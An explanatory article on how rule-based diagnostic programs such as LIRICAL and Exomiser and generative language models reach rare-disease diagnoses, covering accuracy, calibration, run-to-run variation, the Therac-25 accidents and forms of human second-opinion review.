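# Generative AI and rule-based software in high-stakes diagnosis: reliability, rare diseases and human second opinions

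## What rule-based software, generative models and rare-disease diagnosis are

Diagnostic software takes information about a patient, such as symptoms, laboratory results or DNA data, and returns one or more diseases that could explain it. In older, rule-based software, people write every step between the patient's data and the answer. A newer kind is the large language model, a program trained on very large collections of text to generate text. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that reviews 15 studies, describes a growing body of research since 2023 on using these models to diagnose rare diseases. The two kinds of program reach answers differently, so they also fail differently, and a hospital needs different evidence before it relies on either. Rare diseases are a demanding test for both, because there are thousands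 of possible diagnoses and most doctors will never have seen a patient with any particular one.

### How each kind of system produces an answer

Rule-based software follows steps that people wrote to get from input to output. Some writers call it deductive or traditionally coded software. A simple example is a hospital program that shows a warning whenever a patient's blood potassium exceeds a fixed limit. Rule-based software can be far more elaborate, and a program that calculates with probabilities is still rule-based as long as a person chose the formula and can trace any output back through it.

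Such a program is normally deterministic, meaning that it gives the same output whenever its input and state are the same. Its state includes the data it uses. Exomiser, a widely used traditional program for diagnosing genetic diseases, relies on disease data that its developers release separately from the software, so the same patient's file can produce a different result after a data update.

A generative model produces text or other output piece by piece, using probabilities learned from data. During training, an algorithm adjusts a very large set of numbers, called parameters, until the model's probabilities fit the training data. Nobody writes rules that link symptoms to diseases. When a doctor submits a case, a language model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, selects one of these pieces, adds it to the answer and repeats the process. The selection is usually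 partly random, so the same case can produce different answers on different runs.

A trained classifier falls between rule-based software and a generative model. A typical example is a neural network that sorts photographs of skin lesions into benign and malignant. Like a generative model, it gets its parameters from training, but it computes a score for each category on a fixed list. If the parameters are frozen and the calculation has no random step, the same photograph gets the same scores every time. A system can therefore learn from data without its output varying from run to run, although discussions of AI in medicine often treat the two properties as one. A classifier can choose the wrong category but cannot name a disease outside its list, whereas a language model can produce any string of words, including a plausible description of a disease that does not exist. Researchers use the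 term "hallucination" for a fluent, plausible statement that is false or has no basis in the input.

Many systems combine these kinds of software. For instance, a language model might turn a doctor's notes into standard codes, which a rule-based program then uses to rank diseases. Nguyen and colleagues left studies of that design out of their review because the results would have reflected the ranking program as much as the language model.

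### Accuracy, repeatability, calibration and unfamiliar cases

People who call a diagnostic system "reliable" may have any of four properties in mind, and a system can have one without the others.

Accuracy is how often a system gives the right answer, and repeatability is how often it gives the same answer when someone runs the same case again. A program that returned "influenza" for every patient would be perfectly repeatable but almost always wrong. A model that gave the right diagnosis in nine runs out of ten and a wrong one in the tenth would be fairly accurate but not fully repeatable.

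Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. A system that reports 60% confidence and is right in 60% of cases is well calibrated but only moderately accurate. One that reports 99% confidence and is right in 90% of cases is more accurate but worse calibrated. The difference matters to a doctor deciding which answers to check.

The remaining property is behaviour on unfamiliar input, meaning cases unlike those the developers used to build or train the system. A system with good average accuracy can still do poorly on such cases. Nguyen and colleagues report that MINT, a language model with further training for rare-disease diagnosis, ranked the correct disease first in 47.6% of cases when the disease had appeared in its training data and in 7.0% when it had not. A comparison system that retrieved outside reference material did better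 on the unfamiliar diseases, but still ranked the correct one first in only 13.8% of cases.

### How many rare diseases and patients there are

The European Union counts a disease as rare if it affects no more than 1 in 2,000 people. US law sets the threshold at fewer than 200,000 people in the country, which came to 86 per 100,000 when Congress passed the Orphan Drug Act in 1983. Rare Diseases International, a patient federation, has since worked with the World Health Organization on a common description, which also uses 1 in 2,000.

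The number of diseases depends on what counts as a single disease. Orphanet, a European reference database, listed 6,527 rare disorders in July 2025 (Lucano, Lagorce and colleagues, 2026, *The Orphanet Nomenclature and Classification of Rare Diseases for Improved Patient Recognition*). Lucano and colleagues, who work on Orphanet, say that the higher figures in circulation, those above 10,000, come from merged databases that count groups, diseases and subtypes together. For example, the disease catalogue described in *Mondo* (Vasilevsky, Toro and colleagues, 2025) divides developmental and epileptic encephalopathy into more than 100 subtypes according to the gene involved. Both ways of counting are valid, since doctors can recognise the broader condition from its signs, while a geneticist may need the exact subtype. The choice affects how researchers score a diagnostic program, because they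 have to decide whether the right condition with the wrong subtype is a correct answer.

Estimates of the number of patients also vary widely. *Estimating cumulative point prevalence of rare diseases* (Nguengang Wakap, Lambert and colleagues, 2019) estimates that 3.5–5.9% of the world's population, or 263–446 million people, have a rare disease at any one time. The researchers called this conservative because it left out rare cancers, rare infections and many diseases without usable data. Lucano and colleagues give a more recent range of 329–624 million.

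These patients are spread very unevenly across the diseases. In the analysis by Nguengang Wakap and colleagues, 84.5% of the diseases affected fewer than one person in a million, while 149 relatively common ones accounted for nearly four-fifths of the patients. A program that recognised only those 149 could therefore help most people with a rare disease and still fail on almost every disease in the catalogue. Its measured accuracy would depend heavily on which cases were used to test it.

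### From first symptom to diagnosis

Patients with rare diseases often wait years for a diagnosis, a period specialists call the diagnostic odyssey. Nguyen and colleagues put the average delay at four to eight years, while Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2026) give five to seven.

*Time to diagnosis and determinants of diagnostic delays* (Faye, Crocione and colleagues, 2024) draws on the largest set of patient reports behind such figures, a survey of 6,507 patients and close relatives in 41 European countries. It found an average of 4.7 years between first symptoms and confirmed diagnosis. Half of the patients had a diagnosis within about nine months, but a quarter waited more than five years, which raised the average. Most of the delay came after the patient had first sought medical help. The survey relied on volunteers and their memory of dates, and the analysis left out people who were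 still undiagnosed. Lucano and colleagues, citing the experience of expert centres, put this group at up to half of all rare-disease patients. The International Rare Diseases Research Consortium holds that doctors should be able to diagnose a known rare disease within a year, a standard that Benito-Lozano, López-Villalba and colleagues (2022) used in *Diagnostic delay in rare diseases*.

The search usually begins with the patient's signs and symptoms, which geneticists call the phenotype. Doctors describe the same sign in many different words, so most diagnostic programs for genetic disease use the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), a vocabulary that gives each sign a standard code and places it under more general terms. *The Human Phenotype Ontology in 2024* (Gargano, Matentzoglu and colleagues, 2023) reports that the ontology also contains profiles of more than 8,100 rare diseases. The profile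 of Marfan syndrome, a disorder of connective tissue, includes "arachnodactyly" (long, slender fingers) and "ectopia lentis" (a displaced lens in the eye). An earlier article, *The Human Phenotype Ontology*, reported 46 other terms in that profile. A program can compare a patient's codes with every profile and look for the closest matches. The quality of the match depends on the description of the patient. In the 5,213 published cases that Reese and colleagues assembled, the average patient had 16 terms, but about a third had fewer than five.

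DNA is the other main source of evidence, because about 72% of the disorders in Orphanet are genetic. In genome sequencing, a laboratory reads nearly all of a patient's DNA, while in exome sequencing it reads only the parts that carry instructions for making proteins. Software then lists the variants, the places where the patient's DNA differs from a reference sequence. Everyone has many variants, most of them harmless. Nguyen and colleagues note that even after filtering, a typical report can contain hundreds of candidates. Someone then has to work out which of them, if any, fits the patient's signs.

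These systems usually produce a ranked list of possible diagnoses. Researchers score such lists by top-*k* recall, the share of cases in which the right diagnosis is among the first *k* suggestions. If the right disease is fourth on the list, the case counts as a success for top-10 recall and a failure for top-1. Top-10 recall is the relevant measure for a specialist who investigates all ten entries, and top-1 for a doctor who acts only on the first.

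### Why the field is a hard test

Systems that learn from examples have very few to learn from for most rare diseases. Nguengang Wakap and colleagues counted 2,840 diseases for which the only epidemiological records were individual case or family reports. There were 89,098 of these reports in total, an average of about 31 per disease.

Scarce data affects hand-built programs too, because someone has to fill in their disease profiles. One entry in the HPO records that 9 of 43 people (21%) with sialidosis type II, an inherited metabolic disease, had a cherry-red spot at the back of the eye. With so few patients, the true frequency could plausibly be between about 11% and 35%. Descriptions written for doctors are also incomplete. The US National Organization for Rare Disorders lists more than 10,000 diseases but has full expert reports on 1,320 of them, according to *Reframing AI for Rare Disease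 Recognition*. Orphanet added an average of 123 disorders a year to its catalogue between 2020 and 2025, so a model that isn't retrained or a database that isn't updated soon falls behind.

Rarity also makes false alarms hard to avoid. If a disease affects 1 person in 100,000, and a program flags 99% of those who have it and 0.1% of those who do not, then among a million people it would flag about 10 with the disease and 1,000 without it. Patients at specialist clinics are more likely to have the disease, since other doctors have already ruled out many common explanations, but false alarms remain a problem when thousands of diseases could explain the same signs.

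A missed diagnosis can deprive a patient of treatment, and a family of genetic counselling before they have another child. A false diagnosis can lead to the wrong treatment and tends to end the search for the right disease. Often the same patient experiences both. In the survey by Faye and colleagues, 73% of respondents reported at least one misdiagnosis, which included having their symptoms dismissed or considered psychological. Of these people, 68% reported a delay in getting the most appropriate care and 52% reported inappropriate care.

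### What "mandatory second opinion" can mean

These risks are the usual argument for human confirmation, a rule or practice under which an AI suggestion has no effect until a qualified person accepts it. People also use the term "mandatory second opinion", which covers several arrangements that offer different protection.

In the simplest form of human review, one clinician reads the program's suggestion and signs it off. The clinician is responsible for the decision but sees the program's answer before forming a view. This leaves room for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when it is wrong.

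In a stricter arrangement, two qualified people assess the case separately. How much this adds depends on how independent their assessments are. If both have read the same suggestion, or the second knows what the first concluded, they may well make the same mistake.

Unlike the other arrangements, which add judgement, laboratory confirmation adds new evidence. A laboratory can retest the patient's DNA to establish whether the suspected variant is there, which rules out a sequencing error or an invented finding. Someone still has to interpret the result, because a variant's presence does not prove that it causes the disease.

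Hospitals can combine these checks. In a study at Boston Children's Hospital, experts used a model's suggestions to make the final diagnosis, and a certified laboratory confirmed it before families heard the result (ABC News, *AI model helps some patients get diagnoses after years of uncertainty*, 2026).

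## How rule-based diagnostic software reaches an answer and where it fails

Someone who has to confirm a program's suggestion can check it better if they can see how the program reached it, which rule-based software in principle allows. Two examples are Exomiser and a similar program, LIRICAL, which rank candidates from a patient's HPO terms, usually together with a file of DNA variants.

### How LIRICAL weighs findings

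*Interpretable Clinical Genomics with a Likelihood Ratio Paradigm* (Robinson, Ravanmehr and colleagues, 2020) describes how LIRICAL treats each sign as a diagnostic test. For every candidate disease, it calculates each sign's likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the sign in someone who has the disease divided by its probability in someone who does not. A sign counts in favour of the disease if its ratio is above 1 and against it if the ratio is below 1.

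The first probability comes from the disease's HPO profile. For instance, 19 of 437 people with neurofibromatosis type 1 had seizures, so LIRICAL uses about 4%. For the second, LIRICAL assumes that the patient has some genetic disease and averages the sign's frequency across all the other diseases in the database, because it would be difficult to measure how common each of some 13,000 abnormalities is in the general population.

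The patient's DNA gets a ratio too. It depends on how many harmful-looking variants the relevant gene contains, how many the disease requires and how often such variants occur in the general population. LIRICAL then multiplies all the ratios together. It combines the product, *LR*, with the pretest probability, *p*, which is the probability of the disease before anyone considers the findings:

posttest probability = (*p* × *LR*) / (1 − *p* + *p* × *LR*)

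The same calculation is easier to follow in odds, where each ratio multiplies the odds so far. All the numbers in this example are invented. A disease starts with odds of 1 to 9,999, or one chance in 10,000, and the patient has three findings.

| Finding | Frequency in the disease | Frequency in other diseases | Likelihood ratio | Odds after this finding | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.018 | 50 | 50 to 9,999 | 0.5% |
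| B | 0.6 | 0.03 | 20 | 1,000 to 9,999 | 9% |
| C | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 | 10,000 to 9,999 | 50% |

Three fairly ordinary findings have raised the probability of the diagnosis from very low to 50%. The calculation has no random steps, so the same findings will always give 50%, and anyone with a calculator can repeat it and see which finding contributed most.

The same is true of LIRICAL's real output. In one simulated case from Robinson and colleagues, the second-ranked disease had a combined ratio of about 249, and every disease started with a probability of 1 in 7,596. Putting those two numbers into the formula gives 3.2%, the figure LIRICAL reported.

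### What the probabilities assume

Anyone can check this calculation, but it may still rest on doubtful assumptions. Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the findings are independent. If finding C in the example is merely a consequence of finding B and adds no information, the correct probability is 9%, and the program's figure is more than five times too high.

Signs of genetic disease often occur together. The patient in the simulated case had poor coordination, misjudged movements, slurred speech and a shrunken cerebellum, the part of the brain that coordinates movement. LIRICAL counted these as four separate pieces of evidence, although damage to the cerebellum could explain all of them. This probably distorts the probabilities more than the ranking, because it also makes other diseases of the cerebellum look more likely.

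LIRICAL also compares each disease with the average of all the others, not directly with its closest alternative. In a simulated case of Marfan syndrome, it gave that disease a probability of 100% and a related syndrome 99%. A doctor would do better to read these figures as measures of how well each disease fits the case than as probabilities that add up to 100%.

The equal starting probabilities are another simplification. Robinson and colleagues considered them reasonable for large sequencing projects, assuming that doctors would already have recognised the more common diseases. But a clinic for skeletal disorders will mostly see skeletal disorders. To allow for such differences, *Leveraging clinical intuition to improve accuracy of phenotype-driven prioritization* (Beckwith, Danis and colleagues, 2024) introduces ClintLR, an extension that lets a doctor raise the starting probability for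 a group of diseases. One of its middle settings raises it about sixfold. In the invented example, that would lift the result from 50% to about 86% without any new finding.

In tests on 787 published cases, the extension moved the correct disease up the list. However, Beckwith and colleagues had chosen groups that contained the correct disease, so the tests measured how much a correct hunch helps. They warn that a wrong hunch can move the correct disease down the list.

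### How Exomiser filters and scores variants

Exomiser puts more weight on the DNA. *An Improved Phenotype-Driven Tool for Rare Mendelian Variant Prioritization* (Cipriani, Pontikos and colleagues, 2020) describes how version 12 works and how it performed on data from 134 patients with inherited eye diseases who already had a genetic diagnosis.

It first filters out variants that have poor-quality data, are of a kind unlikely to matter, are too common to cause a rare disease or do not fit the expected pattern of inheritance. On average, 474 variants in 358 genes remained for each patient.

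Exomiser then gives every remaining variant a score between 0 and 1 by multiplying a score for rarity by a score for predicted harm. The rarity score is 1.13533 − 0.13533 × *e*^(100*f*), where *f* is the variant's highest frequency in any reference database. It equals 1 for a variant absent from the databases, 0.77 for one with a frequency of 1%, and 0 for any above 2%.

Exomiser also gives each gene a phenotype score. It compares the patient's HPO terms with the profiles of diseases linked to the gene, with the features of mice and zebrafish that carry an altered version of it, and with data on genes whose proteins interact with its own, then keeps the best match. Two terms can match without being identical, and the match is closer when the narrowest term that covers both is more specific. Two terms covered by "cataract" therefore match more closely than two covered only by "abnormality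 of the eye". Exomiser halves the score if the patient's variants do not fit the inheritance pattern recorded for the matching disease.

Finally, a formula combines the two scores. For a patient with Usher syndrome, which affects hearing and sight, Exomiser found two damaging variants in one gene. They scored 1.0 and 0.849, which average to 0.924. Combining this average with the phenotype score of 0.780 gave 0.965, which put the correct gene first. When Cipriani and colleagues switched off the phenotype score, the share of patients with the right variants in first place fell from 74% to 3%.

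Parts of this software were learned from data. An algorithm fitted the weights in the final formula to 10,000 disease-causing and 10,000 harmless variants. Some of the optional predictors of harm are neural networks, including AlphaMissense, which *Phenotype-first patient matching with SimPheny identifies diagnostic candidates beyond curated gene associations* (2026) used with Exomiser. LIRICAL takes its harm predictions from Exomiser, so it can inherit these learned parts. The result is still repeatable, but a geneticist checking the arithmetic cannot trace a neural network's score to a rule that a person wrote.

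### Why MYCIN and INTERNIST-1 stayed out of routine care

Programs of this kind date back to the 1970s. MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues developed at Stanford University, used several hundred if–then rules to recommend antibiotics for serious infections. Each rule had a certainty factor, a number between −1 and 1 that expressed how strongly the evidence supported a conclusion. Two rules that favoured the same bacterium with factors of 0.6 and 0.5 gave a combined factor of 0.6 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.8. Experts supplied the numbers because the data for true probabilities did not exist. In 1986, the computer scientist David Heckerman showed that certainty factors could be reinterpreted as likelihood ratios with similar independence assumptions, which makes MYCIN a fairly direct ancestor of LIRICAL.

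INTERNIST-1, from the University of Pittsburgh, covered more than 500 diseases across internal medicine. Its developers gave each link between a disease and a finding two scores, one for how strongly the finding suggested the disease and one for how often the disease produced the finding. HPO profiles record such frequencies today.

Neither program entered routine care. MYCIN had no connection to patient records, so a consultation meant typing answers at a terminal for about half an hour, and it was unclear who would be liable for a mistake. These problems mattered more than any weakness in its advice. In a 1979 evaluation, specialists who did not know the source of each recommendation rated 65% of MYCIN's as acceptable, while the five Stanford faculty members in the comparison scored between 42.5% and 62.5%.

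Randolph Miller, Harry Pople and Jack Myers, who built INTERNIST-1, tested it on 19 difficult published cases and concluded in 1982 that it was not reliable enough for clinical use. Among other things, it could not account for how a disease develops over time or explain its conclusions.

Sequencing has since reduced the amount of data that users must type in, because it supplies the genetic variants as a file. Reese and colleagues report that the UK's Genomic Medicine Service now uses Exomiser.

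### What formal verification proves

Testing a program shows only how it behaves on the cases tested. Formal verification is a computer-checked mathematical proof that the code does what a written specification requires for every possible input.

One well-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel, the core program that controls other programs' access to the hardware. Researchers in Australia completed the main proof in 2009. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C code, and the proof took roughly 20 person-years. It rules out whole classes of error, such as crashes caused by the code reading from an invalid address. Its stated assumptions include that the hardware works correctly. The researchers also initially had to assume that the compiler, which translates C into machine instructions, was correct, but later work removed that assumption.

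Such a proof does not show that the specification itself is right. A proof about LIRICAL could establish that it multiplies the ratios correctly for every possible patient, but not that the frequencies in the database are accurate, that the findings are independent or that equal starting probabilities suit a particular clinic. "Name the right disease" could not serve as the specification, because a proof needs a precise definition of the right output for each input, and doctors have no such definition for diagnosis.

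### Wrong rules, missing knowledge and bad input

Leveson and Turner (1993) wrote in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* that most computer-related accidents had come from errors in the requirements, such as failing to provide for a situation, rather than from coding errors.

A flawed rule affected Exomiser's results for one patient with Stickler syndrome, a disorder of connective tissue. The patient's disease was recessive, meaning that two altered copies of the gene are needed to cause it. OMIM, a catalogue of genetic diseases, listed the closest match as dominant, meaning that one copy is enough. Exomiser therefore halved the phenotype score from 0.755 to 0.378, and the correct gene ranked 39th. Orphanet did list a recessive form, but the rule used only OMIM's entry. Formal verification would not have caught this, because the code followed the rule exactly.

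Default values are also rules, and they can skew results. *Phenotype-driven strategies for exome prioritization of human Mendelian disease genes* (2015) reports that the original Exomiser gave genes with no data a phenotype score of 0.6. An unstudied gene could therefore score higher than one whose known effects moderately resembled the patient's condition. Later versions instead estimate the score from related genes.

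Missing knowledge causes a different kind of failure. Another patient's disease came from the gene *DHX38*, which researchers had already linked to inherited blindness. Exomiser's database did not yet contain the link, so the program relied on a weak resemblance to a disease of an interacting gene and ranked *DHX38* seventh. Kafkas, Abdelhakim and colleagues (2025), in *The application of Large Language Models to the phenotype-based prioritization*, describe incomplete databases as a general constraint on such programs. People can fill these gaps once they find them. In *Curation and expansion of the Human Phenotype Ontology for systemic autoinflammatory diseases* (2023), researchers added information on one group of diseases and got better matches.

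A gap in the database can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. If a disease profile lists a finding without a frequency, LIRICAL calculates as if everyone with the disease has it. In the invented example, removing the frequency for finding C would raise its likelihood ratio from 10 to 20 and the final probability from 50% to 67%.

Errors in the input can be worse, especially when the diagnostic software filters strictly. In the study by Cipriani and colleagues, Exomiser discarded two patients' disease-causing variants at the first stage because the sequencing software had miscounted the altered copies. In one case, there was little data for that stretch of DNA, and the sequencing software recorded one altered copy instead of two. Exomiser's filter for recessive diseases then removed the variant, so the right answer was missing from the list. Researchers had found it only by inspecting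 the raw data by hand.

LIRICAL penalises such a mismatch without discarding the candidate. Robinson and colleagues tested this by deleting one of the two disease-causing variants from each of 221 recessive cases. The share of cases in which LIRICAL ranked the right gene first fell from 84.6% to 62.0%, while Exomiser's share fell from 71.0% to 20.1%.

LIRICAL is still sensitive to wrongly coded signs. A sign unrelated to anything in a disease's profile gets a ratio of 1/100, and one that the profile explicitly excludes gets 1/1,000. If someone codes finding C as an unrelated sign, the product of the three ratios drops from 10,000 to 10, and the probability falls from 50% to 0.1%. Leaving the finding out would have given 9%, so a doctor who is unsure of a sign may do less harm by omitting it. Vague descriptions lower the probability less. When Robinson and colleagues added two random terms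 to each of 384 published cases and replaced the original terms with much more general ones, the average probability of the correct diagnosis fell from 67% to 50%.

### The Therac-25 accidents

An investigator can reproduce all of these failures by running the same file again. Timing faults are much harder to find because the result depends on exactly when each event occurs. The best-known example in medicine comes from the Therac-25, a radiation treatment machine that gave patients massive overdoses on six known occasions between June 1985 and January 1987. Eleven of the machines were in use, five in the United States and six in Canada.

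The Therac-25 could treat patients with either electrons or X-rays. To produce X-rays, it fired a much stronger electron beam at a metal target, so the beam's strength had to match the position of the equipment in front of it. Earlier models had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks that stopped the beam if something was wrong. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), relied more on software for this in the Therac-25. According to Leveson and Turner, a single programmer wrote the software, partly by adapting code from the earlier machines.

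On 21 March 1986, a man came to a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, for his ninth treatment, a dose of 180 rads to his back. The operator typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons, then moved the cursor up and corrected it. The screen showed that the beam was ready, but when she started the treatment, the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the centre's manuals did not explain, and a dose far below what she had requested. The intercom was broken and the video monitor was unplugged. She was used to harmless interruptions, so she pressed the key to continue. The patient had already felt something like an electric shock and was trying to get up when the beam struck him again. Later simulations put the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads. He died five months after the treatment.

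AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day, could not reproduce the message and suggested an electrical problem. The centre found none and resumed treatment. On 11 April, the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who died three weeks later.

Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, then worked with the operator until they could produce the message at will by making the correction quickly. Leveson and Turner explain why speed mattered. One part of the program read the treatment mode and set the strength of the beam, while another part, running at the same time, positioned the equipment. Setting the magnets took about eight seconds. The program was supposed to check for corrections during that time, but because of a coding error it checked only during the first of several short delays. If the operator made a correction after that and finished before the eight seconds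 were up, the equipment moved to the electron position while the beam kept its X-ray settings. The screen showed the corrected prescription, and no other check compared the beam settings with the equipment's position.

The program was still strictly deterministic, since the same keystrokes at the same moments would have had the same effect. But no one had recorded the timing or thought of it as part of the input. The fault also appeared only once an operator was experienced enough to type fast. The Tyler centre had treated more than 500 patients in two years before its first accident, and AECL cited 2,700 hours of use as testing.

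AECL's safety analysis left out software errors and put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, without justification. Such claims affected how hospitals investigated injuries. When a woman in Yakima, Washington, developed striped burns in December 1985, the staff did not suspect an overdose, partly because AECL had told them that recent changes had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer.

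Correcting the fault behind the Tyler deaths did not make the machine safe, because a different fault caused the final accident, in Yakima in January 1987. A counter that could hold only 256 values returned to zero on every 256th pass, and the program skipped a safety check whenever the counter was zero. Leveson and Turner argue that complex software will always contain another bug, and that the basic mistake was building a machine whose safety depended on the software.

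The older Therac-20 supports their argument. It had the same fault as the machine in Tyler, and students learning to use it at the University of Chicago regularly blew its fuses with their unusual corrections. The fault was only a nuisance because the independent circuits kept the beam off. Three decades later, Leveson found in *The Therac-25* (2017) that where hardware backups still existed, software often controlled them.

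## Why a generative model can give different answers to the same case

The Therac-25 could respond differently to what looked like the same instructions because of a fault its manufacturer had overlooked. A language model's answers normally vary by design, because the software draws each new piece of text at random. Some variation usually remains even when developers switch the random draw off.

### How a model selects the next word

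Engineers call the pieces of text tokens. A token is a word or part of a word, so the name of a disease often takes several. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 100%. Shyr, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility*, give the formula, in which *z* is a token's score and *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how varied the output is:

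probability of token *i* = *e*^(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / (sum of *e*^(*z*ⱼ/*T*) over all tokens *j*)

Suppose a model is about to name a diagnosis and only three are possible, each a single token. The scores in this example are invented.

| Diagnosis | Score | Probability at temperature 1 | Probability at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 55% | 71% |
| B | 1.5 | 33% | 26% |
| C | 0.5 | 12% | 4% |

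At temperature 1, the three exponentials are 7.39, 4.48 and 1.65. They add up to 13.52, so diagnosis A gets 7.39/13.52, or 55%. At temperature 0.5, the formula doubles every score before taking the exponential, which widens the gaps between them. Two runs would name the same diagnosis 42% of the time at temperature 1 and 57% at temperature 0.5.

Lowering the temperature makes the answers more consistent but does not change the order of the diagnoses. If the patient has disease B, the model gives the right answer 26% of the time at the lower temperature, down from 33%.

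As the temperature approaches 0, the probability of diagnosis A approaches 100%. The formula divides by the temperature, so it can't be used at exactly 0. At that setting, software picks the highest-scoring token every time, a method called greedy decoding. Many systems also discard unlikely tokens before drawing one. Shyr and colleagues, for example, kept only the 30 most likely tokens at each step.

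### How one word steers the rest of an answer

Each token becomes part of the input for the next one, so a single draw can change everything that follows. If a patient is tall and has a displaced lens, and the model has just produced "The most likely diagnosis is Marfan syndrome", the most probable continuation is a list of reasons for Marfan syndrome and a recommendation to examine the aorta. If the draw has instead produced "homocystinuria", a metabolic disease that can also displace the lens, the model is likely to continue with reasons for that disease and a blood test for it. The explanation will sound convincing either way, so a doctor should not count it as separate evidence for the diagnosis that came before it. Many current models generate a long chain of reasoning before they name a diagnosis, and their answers may already diverge when that reasoning emphasises one symptom over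 another.

Long answers rarely repeat word for word. Even if the most likely token had a 99% chance at every step, a 300-token answer would contain only most-likely tokens about 5% of the time. Most of these differences are harmless, so researchers try to separate changes in wording from changes in the conclusion. In one test in *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026), the model Mistral Large returned three differently worded diagnoses, all in the same clinical category.

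### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee identical answers

Many current models do not allow a temperature of 0, the obvious setting to try for getting the same answer every time. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (Suzuki, 2026) tested seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each through two access routes. The models judged whether documents about blood glucose meters met regulatory requirements, and each answer included a label such as "Satisfied" or "Not satisfied". Eight of the 14 combinations of model and route rejected a temperature of 0, and four accepted the setting but ignored it. Only Claude Haiku 4.5, an older and smaller model, ran at 0. Even then, when each prompt was run five times through Anthropic's own service, the label changed at least once on 4 of 70 prompts.

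The cause is that computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. A computer that keeps only three significant digits would round 1,000 plus 4 back to 1,000, and adding another 4 would again give 1,000. If it added the two 4s first, it would get 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits, but a language model requires an enormous number of additions for every token. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one scores higher.

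*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines published in September 2025, attributes the changing order mainly to changes in how many users' requests a server processes together. This number depends on how busy the server is, and it affects how the software splits up its sums. A patient's case can therefore get a different answer because more people are using the service. Another common explanation is that graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run these models, do many calculations at once and finish them in an unpredictable sequence. The paper rejects this as the main cause because the operations that a language model needs to generate text give exactly the same result when a GPU repeats them on the same group of requests.

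Like the Therac-25, a generative model is deterministic if everything that affects its output counts as input. But that input includes other requests, which the user of a commercial service can neither see nor control.

To measure the effect, the company gave a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The 1,000 responses included 80 distinct texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

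The remedy is to make the software add the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, a property called batch invariance. With this change, all 1,000 texts were identical. The software runs more slowly, however, because it can no longer choose the fastest way to divide the work. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 answers took 55 seconds instead of 26, then 42 after the company improved part of the code.

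Later tests support this explanation. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (*Same Patient, Different Order*, 2026) ran two small models on their own hardware at temperature 0, repeating identical requests 20 times. The text was always the same when the computer handled one request at a time, but it varied in 4 of 12 tests when other requests were running. Suzuki sent requests to the open model Gemma 4 31B from eight senders at once. Without batch invariance, the output varied on 58 of 70 prompts and the label on 5. Turning on batch invariance eliminated the variation, but the run took 18% longer.

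Even then, the answer depends on the hardware. When Suzuki moved the whole system to another type of GPU, 30 of 650 labels changed although the prompts were identical. A hospital that wanted to reproduce an answer years later would have to keep the model, the software and suitable hardware. It could do this only with a model it runs itself, since commercial providers retire old versions, often at a few months' notice.

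### Changes in the prompt, the model and the sources

Two doctors will rarely describe the same case in the same words. Draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore distinguishes repeatability, which is agreement under the same conditions, from reproducibility, which is agreement under different conditions specified in advance. Shyr and colleagues tested both by giving three models the same cases with five different instructions. One told the model to reason like a statistician who updates probabilities, and another told it to rely on intuition. The instructions affected how much the answers varied from run to run. ChatGPT-4's answers were most consistent in meaning with the statistical instruction.

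A language model's answer can also depend on the order of the information, because its probabilities depend on the whole sequence of tokens. LIRICAL, by contrast, multiplies likelihood ratios, so its result is the same in whatever order a doctor enters the signs. Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *RareCollab* that, in their earlier work, a model's ranking of candidate genes depended on the order in which the prompt listed them. Their newer system has the model assess each candidate separately and then combines the assessments.

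A provider can also change a model without changing its name. Kızıltoprak, Karaca and Uslu (2026), in *Staging and Grading Advanced Periodontitis with Large Language Models*, recorded the model name shown on each company's website during their tests. They warn that the same name does not guarantee the same model, because the companies do not disclose what is behind it. Suzuki may have seen such a change. On each of two days, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave each prompt the same label in all five runs, but for one or two prompts, depending on the route, the label differed between the days. A test on a single day would have made the labels look perfectly stable. A change in the servers could equally have caused the difference, and a customer cannot check this.

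Systems that search the web add another source of variation, because the pages they find become part of the prompt. If a page changes or a search engine ranks it lower, the model receives different input for the same case. Searching a fixed collection does not always prevent this. When Suzuki rebuilt a standard search index from exactly the same data, the results changed for 3 of 33 queries. A hospital investigating a changed diagnosis would therefore need a record of the retrieved pages as well as the original prompt.

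### How often answers to clinical cases change

Qi and colleagues measured the repeatability of RareCollab, which uses an open OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20B, to weigh evidence from a rare-disease patient's DNA, RNA and signs. They ran it five times on data from 119 patients of the US Undiagnosed Diseases Network whose disease-causing gene was already known. For each patient, they calculated 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of runs that ranked the right gene first. If three of the five runs did so, the result is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 48%.

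On average, two runs had a 9.3% chance of disagreeing about first place and a 2.0% chance of disagreeing about a place in the top ten. The formula allows a run to be compared with itself, so the figures for two different runs should be a quarter higher, about 11.6% and 2.5%. The variation matters much less to someone who investigates all ten suggestions.

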